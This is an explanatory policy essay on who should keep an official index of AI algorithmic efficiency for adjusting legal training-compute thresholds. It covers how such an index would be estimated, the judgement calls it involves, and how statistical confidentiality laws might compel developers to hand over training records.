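# Who should keep an official index of AI algorithmic progress

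## What an official efficiency index would do

An official efficiency index for artificial intelligence would be a published series of numbers showing how much improved methods have reduced the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability. No government or international body appears to publish one as of December 2026. The idea comes from regulation. Several laws apply to AI models according to how much computation went into training them, and as methods improve, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model. A government could correct for this by tying the legal threshold to an index. Whoever computed the index would then help decide which models, and therefore which companies, the law covers.

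### Training compute and compute thresholds

To train a model, a developer feeds it a large body of data while computers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The figure is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

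A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for its reporting duties until President Trump revoked it, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

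Lawmakers chose compute because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and that closer tests of its abilities should then determine which precautions it needs.

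### Why a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from better model designs and training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this progress, measured as performance per FLOP, from progress in chips, measured as FLOP per dollar. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP without changing what the resulting model can do, whereas better algorithms make that model more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the effect of better algorithms in two ways, as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. An index meant for adjusting thresholds needs the first measure, because the law states its limit in compute.

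Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP because, in the year it passes, that is how much compute it takes to build a model that worries lawmakers. If methods improve threefold each year, an equally capable model needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By the third year, a developer can build that model with a twenty-seventh of the original compute and fall outside the law. Threefold is a cautious assumption, since *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

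Something like this has already happened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, also reported his view that a law relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relayed a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the main run. The largest Claude models may still have crossed the threshold, but a threshold that misses several frontier models does not do what its drafters intended.

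### Dividing the threshold by the index

An efficiency index starts at 1 on a base date and rises as methods improve. An index of 3 means that a developer needs a third of the compute it would have needed on the base date for the same performance. The basic rule follows directly:

threshold today = starting threshold ÷ index

With a starting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and an index of 3, the threshold today is 10^26 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same rule gives the index that a proposed threshold implies. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that regulators lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which is the change an index of 10 would produce.

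Some earlier proposals get the same result by adjusting the model's figure instead of the threshold. They use effective compute, which is the compute a model would have needed without the algorithmic progress since some reference point. If a model is trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP when the index stands at 3, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26. That is over the original threshold of 10^26, just as its actual compute is over the adjusted threshold of 3.3 × 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the idea as "similar to inflation adjustments" and gives the example of a law that refers to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. Treaty proposals have mostly been vaguer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of them, finds that they expect periodic revision as algorithms improve.

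Two properties of the rule matter when choosing a custodian, the body or group of bodies that computes and certifies the index. First, any error in the index changes the legal threshold, so an index that is 50 percent too high puts the threshold a third too low. Second, the rule cannot work indefinitely. At threefold progress a year, a threshold that began at 10^26 would fall to about 1.9 × 10^20 after twelve years, an amount of compute that a single A100 can perform in a week. *The Closing Window* reaches the same conclusion by considering enforcement, arguing that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

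The index would also fix only one weakness of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of the problem is that developers can make a model more capable outside the training run, for example by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Dividing the threshold by an index of training efficiency would not account for those gains.

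### Reasons to leave the threshold alone or raise it

The rule holds the covered level of ability constant, but a regulator may reasonably want to hold risk constant instead. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because ability is not the same as risk. If defenders get more out of AI than attackers do, or if society learns to cope with what models can do, a model of a given ability does less harm than it would have done a few years before. A threshold aimed at constant risk might then fall more slowly than the index implies, stay where it is or rise. Regulators also set thresholds partly out of precaution, since nobody is sure which models are dangerous. If experience shows that models just above the threshold pose little risk, there is a case for raising it.

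A threshold that follows the index down also increases the burden of oversight. Better algorithms put a given level of ability within reach of start-ups and university groups, and the lower threshold brings them under duties designed for much richer companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), describes the regulator as "pulled in two directions", because a higher threshold keeps the workload manageable but a lower one covers all the models that might be dangerous. Cheaper chips also add to the workload, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator that raises the threshold for that reason accepts more risk.

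Some people meant thresholds to track the frontier rather than a fixed level of ability. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Heim and Koessler similarly read the EU's definition as referring to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. They also sketch a rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute, so that it follows the frontier automatically. Such a rule needs no efficiency index, but it would miss a developer efficient enough to reach the frontier with less than a tenth of the leader's compute.

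These are arguments against letting the index move the threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler say even an automatic threshold should leave regulators room to change it. The arguments are much weaker against measuring algorithmic progress, because a regulator that keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP still needs to know what a model trained with that much compute can now do.

### What exists already

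Researchers have published estimates of algorithmic progress for years, but none has official standing. Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024 that a good measure of effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, perhaps built on a standard basket of tests. They advised against using it in regulation yet, because researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it, and regulators lacked access to the models and the expertise to judge the results.

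The newest data come from developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and Pachocki proposed it as a common yardstick for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the 13 models in OpenAI's record to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic responded in December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026).

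Neither curve is an efficiency index. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute, which developers usually keep secret. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so an outside body could not recompute the series without both the code and the models. As Kaplan notes, loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write software. Publication is also voluntary, so either company could stop at any time.

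### Four jobs, and who would care about the result

Running an official index involves four jobs. The first is collecting the data, above all training records, which are developers' internal figures on compute, data, methods and the resulting performance. The second is computing the index from that data. The third is certifying the value, which means formally declaring it official and fit for legal use. The fourth is applying the value to the threshold, either through a regulator's decision or through a formula in the law.

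One body could do all four jobs, but they require different powers and skills. Collecting requires legal authority or a great deal of trust, and computing requires statistical and technical skill. Applying the index is partly a political decision, because a regulator may have reasons to leave a threshold alone. Officials who both compute and apply the number can avoid an awkward decision by biasing the calculation. Giving these jobs to different bodies means that a regulator that does not want to lower the threshold has to say so.

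A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, shows one way to divide the work between technical experts and governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a technical body propose changes to the compute limits. The body's head could change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

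Nobody has yet fought over an official index, so we have to infer the likely interests from who would have duties under the law. A higher index would lower the threshold and bring more models under the law.

| Group | Why it might want a high index | Why it might want a low index |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Smaller rivals come under the same duties | Fewer of their own models are covered |
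| Small developers | Little reason, unless regulation reassures customers | They stay outside the law |
| Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models | Little reason | They avoid duties that are hard to meet once copies circulate |
| Regulators | Wider coverage | A smaller workload |
| Governments in a technology race | Tighter limits on a rival under a treaty | Lighter duties for their own companies |

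The position of large developers is the hardest to determine. Anthropic is asking for a lower threshold even though it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently. This is some evidence that companies do not always argue for the lightest duties, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would behave when a custodian asked for its records. A developer that withheld data on its most efficient training run would hold the index down without arguing about the formula.

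### Four tests for a custodian

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists factors likely to affect whether and how regulators update thresholds: expertise, data, agency design, and pressure from policymakers, developers and others. These factors suggest four tests for an index.

- Independence from developers. The custodian should not rely for its money, staff or goodwill on the companies whose duties the index affects.
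- Access to training records. It should be able to get comparable figures from all the important developers, including unwilling ones.
- Openness of method. Outsiders should be able to see how the custodian reached a value, and to challenge it.
- Resistance to political and industry pressure. Neither a minister nor a lobbying campaign should be able to change, delay or bury a result.

The last test covers more than the first, because a government office might take no money from developers but still answer to a minister who wants its country's companies left alone.

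Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute could reveal a company's algorithmic advances to its competitors, so a custodian that learns more from confidential records may be able to publish less of its calculations. Developers have the best access today, but they fail the first test by definition.

The custodian also needs staff who understand how frontier models are trained, and most of those people work for the companies being measured. It has to publish often, too. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators re-examine their thresholds at least every couple of months. An index six months out of date is too low by a factor of about 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year, and about 3.2 if they improve tenfold.

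## Judgement calls in the calculation

Dividing a threshold by an index is simple, but producing the index requires a series of choices on which competent researchers disagree. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects published estimates of algorithmic progress that range, with their margins of error, from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho attributes this range mainly to a shortage of good data, made worse by doubtful statistical assumptions. A custodian would face the same shortage, but its figure would have legal force.

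### What the index has to estimate

Researchers express the benefit of a new training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses this gain as a function, f(C), where C is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance. The new method reaches the same level with C ÷ f(C). If f(10^24) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 10^24 FLOP.

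The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ between small and large training runs. For a threshold index, the natural value of C is the starting threshold. The old method is the best one available on the base date, and the new method is the best one available today. The index is then f(C), and the adjusted threshold is C ÷ f(C).

Nobody can observe the gain directly. A custodian would need to know how well the base-date method performs at 10^26 FLOP, and finding out could take a full training run with outdated methods. The custodian therefore has to estimate the gain from small experiments or from models that companies have already trained.

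### Choosing a measure of performance

The definition does not specify what counts as performance. Pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, have become too easy. But it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss and capability scores can also rank models in opposite orders. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137.

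The measure also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss record shows a break in trend that is absent from two capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

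A custodian that prefers benchmarks has to combine many of them, because each covers only a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the method can place all the models on one scale, even pairs with no benchmark in common.

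The scale still depends on which tests go into it. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. It also finds that Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A custodian that added more coding tests would therefore make Anthropic's models look more capable.

Units that seem natural can mislead too. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

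### The reference method and the compute scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the gain varies with the size of the training run and the method of comparison. They began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In each experiment, they removed or replaced one component, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×.

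The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7× over an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, but the combined improvements delivered only 7.9×. A custodian that built an index by multiplying published gains would overstate progress in the same way. With these figures, it would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.3 × 10^25.

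The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. To reach a fairly easy loss target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For a harder target, it needed 29 times less. The reason lies in how quickly each method improves with compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−α under the old method and C^−β under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

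f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, as it was for Transformers, the gain grows as training runs get bigger.

This makes the total very sensitive to scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains of less than 100× in small runs, but they get 3,360× when they extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and quantity of data together account for 88 percent of that larger total on a logarithmic scale. A University of Chicago team, whose work is described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

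The calculation extrapolates far beyond the LSTM runs. Ho notes that these used less than 10^17 FLOP, so even the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude higher, and a threshold of 10^26 is nine orders higher. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers could be sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. Suppose a series of models use more compute each year but no new methods. All are Transformers with "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, but their gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, because larger runs widen the Transformer's advantage. An index tied to the LSTM would therefore lower a threshold from 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

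Using the best method on the base date as the reference avoids this, but that method will become obsolete, and the custodian will then have to link it to a newer one. If f₁ is the gain from the first method to the second and f₂ the gain from the second to the third, the total is f₁(C) × f₂(C ÷ f₁(C)). The custodian has to measure the second gain at the smaller amount of compute that the second method needs, because measuring both at C would give the wrong answer whenever gains depend on scale.

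### Which models enter the sample

Experiments on frontier models are so expensive that most estimates rely on models already released. The researcher needs each model's training compute, performance and release date.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. A later calculation with updated data gave an interval of 1.5× to 64×. Ho concedes that the study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at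 any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses newer models and a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The median rate is 16× a year, but an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level is close to 60×. The choice between these two rates changes the threshold after two years by a factor of 14.

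One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. The critic argued that the developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so any later model that matched them looked like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

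That wider complaint has good grounds. Ho notes that one of the capability levels gives a rate of 30,000× a year. In another example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million×. Most of the difference probably reflects how the two companies train their models rather than a month of algorithmic progress, and somebody has to decide whether such a pair belongs in the sample.

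*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to reduce this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. Its second step uses the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes made with the same methods. It then tracks how b rises over time. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6× a year.

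Only three model families had enough data to estimate k: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Used separately, they give estimates of 5×, 4× and 20× a year. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×. The equation also holds k constant, which rules out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

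Even a sample of only leading models can reflect one company's timing. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that an apparent industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. A custodian that followed only the leader would date the acceleration differently from one that averaged across developers.

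### Whether post-training counts

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out. Scher's capability scores include the gains from post-training, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone, which makes progress look faster. Scher thinks the error is small, because post-training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models. Grok 4 is an exception, and a custodian could not assume that the share will stay small.

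Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Counting that gain would lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. But reasoning models also need more compute each time someone uses them, which offsets part of the compute they appear to save in training.

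A similar question arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depends on leaving out the compute that trained the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate, while Scher includes them. A regulator worried about how little compute a newcomer needs to match an existing model should include distillation, since newcomers can use it, but one that wants to know how far the frontier can advance on a fixed budget has more reason to exclude it. Either way, public information often does not reveal which models are distilled.

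### Filling in missing compute figures

When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), which gives about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Many leading developers publish neither number. Outsiders then have to guess or drop the model, and dropping it tilts the sample towards more open companies.

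Guesses about training compute can be biased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. If a custodian's estimate for the most efficient new model is three times the compute it used, the index will be a third of its true value and the threshold will be three times what it should be.

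Underestimates of compute can also distort the result, because a method that looks for the lowest compute at each capability level will select them. Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× a year until Scher corrected the figures for a couple of small models. The median rate also depends on the standard of evidence, and is 13× a year using only compute estimates rated "confident" but 70× using every available estimate. Access to developers' training records would remove much of this uncertainty, though only for developers that the custodian can compel or persuade to provide them.

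### What the choices do to the threshold

Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. The table applies the 3× rate for 2012–2023 and Scher's two rates for 2023–2025 to a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly rate | Index after two years | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16× | 256 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60× | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

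The first result is close to the EU's current threshold. The last is only about twice the compute that Gundlach and colleagues associate with notable models in 2023. The rates cover different periods and stages of training, so they do not directly contradict one another. A custodian could defend any of these rates by choosing the matching definition of progress, and that choice would change the legal threshold by a factor of up to 400.

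### What a statute can fix in advance

Lawmakers can settle the choices that follow from the law's purpose. If that purpose is to keep covering models as capable as those that needed 10^26 FLOP on the base date, it determines the reference method and compute scale. The law can also require the index to count the same training stages as the threshold does. Other choices depend on evidence that does not yet exist when the law passes.

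| Choice | What a statute can fix | What needs standing expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | The abilities of concern, and whether to test the finished model | Which tests to use and when to replace them |
| Reference method | The best method on the base date | Which method that was, and how to link it to later ones |
| Compute scale | The starting threshold | How to extrapolate from smaller runs |
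| Sample of models | Whether distilled models count, and which developers to include | Whether an unusual model distorts the trend |
| Post-training | Which stages of training count | How to divide compute shared between models |
| Missing compute figures | A standard formula and a minimum standard of evidence | Estimates for developers that disclose little |
| Combining results | The type of average | Whether a sudden change is real |

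The performance measure is the hardest to write into law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months, so a fixed list would soon stop distinguishing between new models. The custodian needs the power to replace tests, subject to rules for changing its methods.

Combining separate studies also calls for judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a single 2024 study for its figure on algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead pools four estimates and gives each a weight. A statute could require pooling, but experts would still have to decide which studies are good enough to include.

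An index can avoid nearly all discretion by measuring something much narrower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target and hardware stay the same, and the main track limits models to 124 million active parameters. The contest still suffers from benchmark hacking, and it cannot detect gains that appear only in larger training runs. A legislature could specify an index that precisely, but it would have little basis for using the result to move a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

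## Compelling developers to hand over training records in confidence

The NanoGPT speedrun needs no secret data, because its contestants publish their code. An index for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on training runs whose details companies keep secret, so a custodian would need some way to make the companies report them. Statistical agencies have long relied on a bargain in which the law forces businesses to answer and the agency promises to use the answers only for statistics. That bargain is harder to strike when the statistic changes the legal duties of the companies that supply the data.

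### The records an index needs

The custodian should first ask for the compute used in each training run, split between pretraining and later stages. It also needs to know how well each model performs, what older methods would have achieved with the same compute, and whether the model was trained on another model's outputs.

| Record | Why the index needs it | What outsiders do without it |
|---|---|---|
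| Compute for each stage of training | It is the quantity that efficiency reduces | Estimate it or drop the model |
| Parameters and training tokens | They provide a check on the compute figure | Guess from the model's speed and price |
| Results on a common set of tests | They show what the compute achieved | Rely on public benchmarks |
| Small trial runs of old and new methods | They show the gain and how it changes with scale | Re-create published methods |
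| Use of other models' outputs | It separates distillation from better methods | Guess, or ignore the problem |
| Unreleased and abandoned runs | They complete the sample | Leave them out |

The small trial runs may be the most useful of these. Developers usually train a series of small models before a large one and extrapolate from them to decide whether a new method is worth using. If a developer plotted performance against compute for its old and new methods, the custodian could read the compute-equivalent gain almost directly from the two curves, without the developer having to explain the new method. But a custodian that saw only the curves could not tell whether the gain came from a better method or from training data that happened to contain the test questions.

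Unreleased models matter because they may be the most advanced. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that developers use some models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. An index built from public models would miss these or include them late.

### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows how much a little internal data can add. The company reported the loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Those losses mean that the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37, 40 and 47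 percent.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is the source of the "seven times faster" figure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Before November, outsiders could suspect this but not measure it.

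Because the record omits training compute, a fall in loss could come from better methods or from more compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's older methods lower the loss by 0.08 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a new model's loss is 0.08 below its predecessor's. If the new model used ten times as much compute, its methods are no more efficient. If it used the same amount, they are ten times more efficient, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should fall to 10^25. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle whether the methods had improved.

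Without that axis, people argue from circumstantial evidence. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it finally solved the problem, it had a backlog of research improvements and unused computing capacity, and it applied both within a few months. gw treats this as the explanation that others must improve on, without claiming that it is definitely true. An index that treated the same break as a new, permanent rate of progress would lower the threshold much too fast.

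### What is wrong with voluntary data

Because the test text is OpenAI's own code, nobody outside the company can confirm that it stayed out of the training data, or see whether it resembles code the models had already trained on. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The blogger doubts this, but neither of them can check.

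Comparing companies is harder still, because loss is an average per token and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one's tokens average three characters and the other's average four. If the first model has a loss of 0.9, the second has a loss of 1.2. *Don't Worry About the Vase* raises the possibility that OpenAI's chart does not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A custodian could avoid the problem by reporting loss per character on text it chose and kept secret from every developer.

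The custodian would still need records of post-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the trend among the leading open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed frontier models. If it does, a custodian that collected only pretraining data would miss around half of the progress.

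OpenAI decided what to release. It chose the models, the test and the date, and it published the figures to support its own proposal for common limits. Kaplan called the release a valuable contribution and added that labs rarely share such data.

Nothing suggests that the figures are false. But Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A custodian needs the figures every quarter, including from companies that gain nothing by sharing them.

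### How statistical law compels and protects

In the United States, some laws require businesses to answer government surveys, and others add protection for what they report. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures, requires multinational companies to answer surveys under the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act. The surveys cover information that companies would rather keep from rivals, such as the sales and research spending of individual foreign affiliates. A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty, and wilful failure is a crime. The government may use the responses only for analytical or statistical purposes and may not publish them in a form that identifies the company.

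The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, is the general US confidentiality statute for data that a federal agency collects under a promise of exclusively statistical use. Officials may not disclose such data in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. An official who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. CIPSEA does not oblige anyone to answer a survey, so the index's custodian would also need a law like BEA's, but one that specifically requires developers to provide training records.

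The European Union has a similar arrangement. Regulation 223/2009, its basic law on statistics, restricts confidential data collected for European statistics to statistical purposes unless the respondent unambiguously agrees to another use. Data count as confidential if they identify a respondent directly or indirectly, so removing a company's name does not by itself end this protection. Other EU regulations or national laws generally impose the duty to answer a particular survey.

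In the United States, BEA's maximum civil penalty for failing to report is in the tens of thousands of dollars, even after adjustment for inflation, which is small for an AI company. BEA gets good data partly because respondents trust it and have little reason to lie. Developers may not trust the keeper of an efficiency index, and they may have more reason to lie to it.

### Whether the index is a statistical use

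CIPSEA forbids using identifiable data for a regulatory purpose that "affects the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". An efficiency index is meant to change legal duties, so its compatibility with CIPSEA depends on whether the law distinguishes publishing an aggregate that has a regulatory effect from using a company's return against that company.

Suppose the index stands at 2, which lowers a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25. A developer reports, in confidence, a model trained with 4 × 10^25. Partly because of that report, the index rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25, so the law now covers the model. The developer's duties have changed, but so have those of every other company above the threshold. The custodian would be forbidden to give the report to the regulator as proof that this developer is over the threshold. The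 regulator would have to find that out through a separate reporting duty.

American milk pricing is a useful analogy for the permitted use. Federal law requires large manufacturers of butter, cheese and certain other dairy products to report their prices and sales to the Department of Agriculture every week. The department publishes averages, which are used in formulas that set the minimum prices many of these manufacturers must pay farmers for milk. A manufacturer's confidential report therefore helps determine its own legal obligations. The department audits the reports, which is necessary because the manufacturers have a financial stake in the result.

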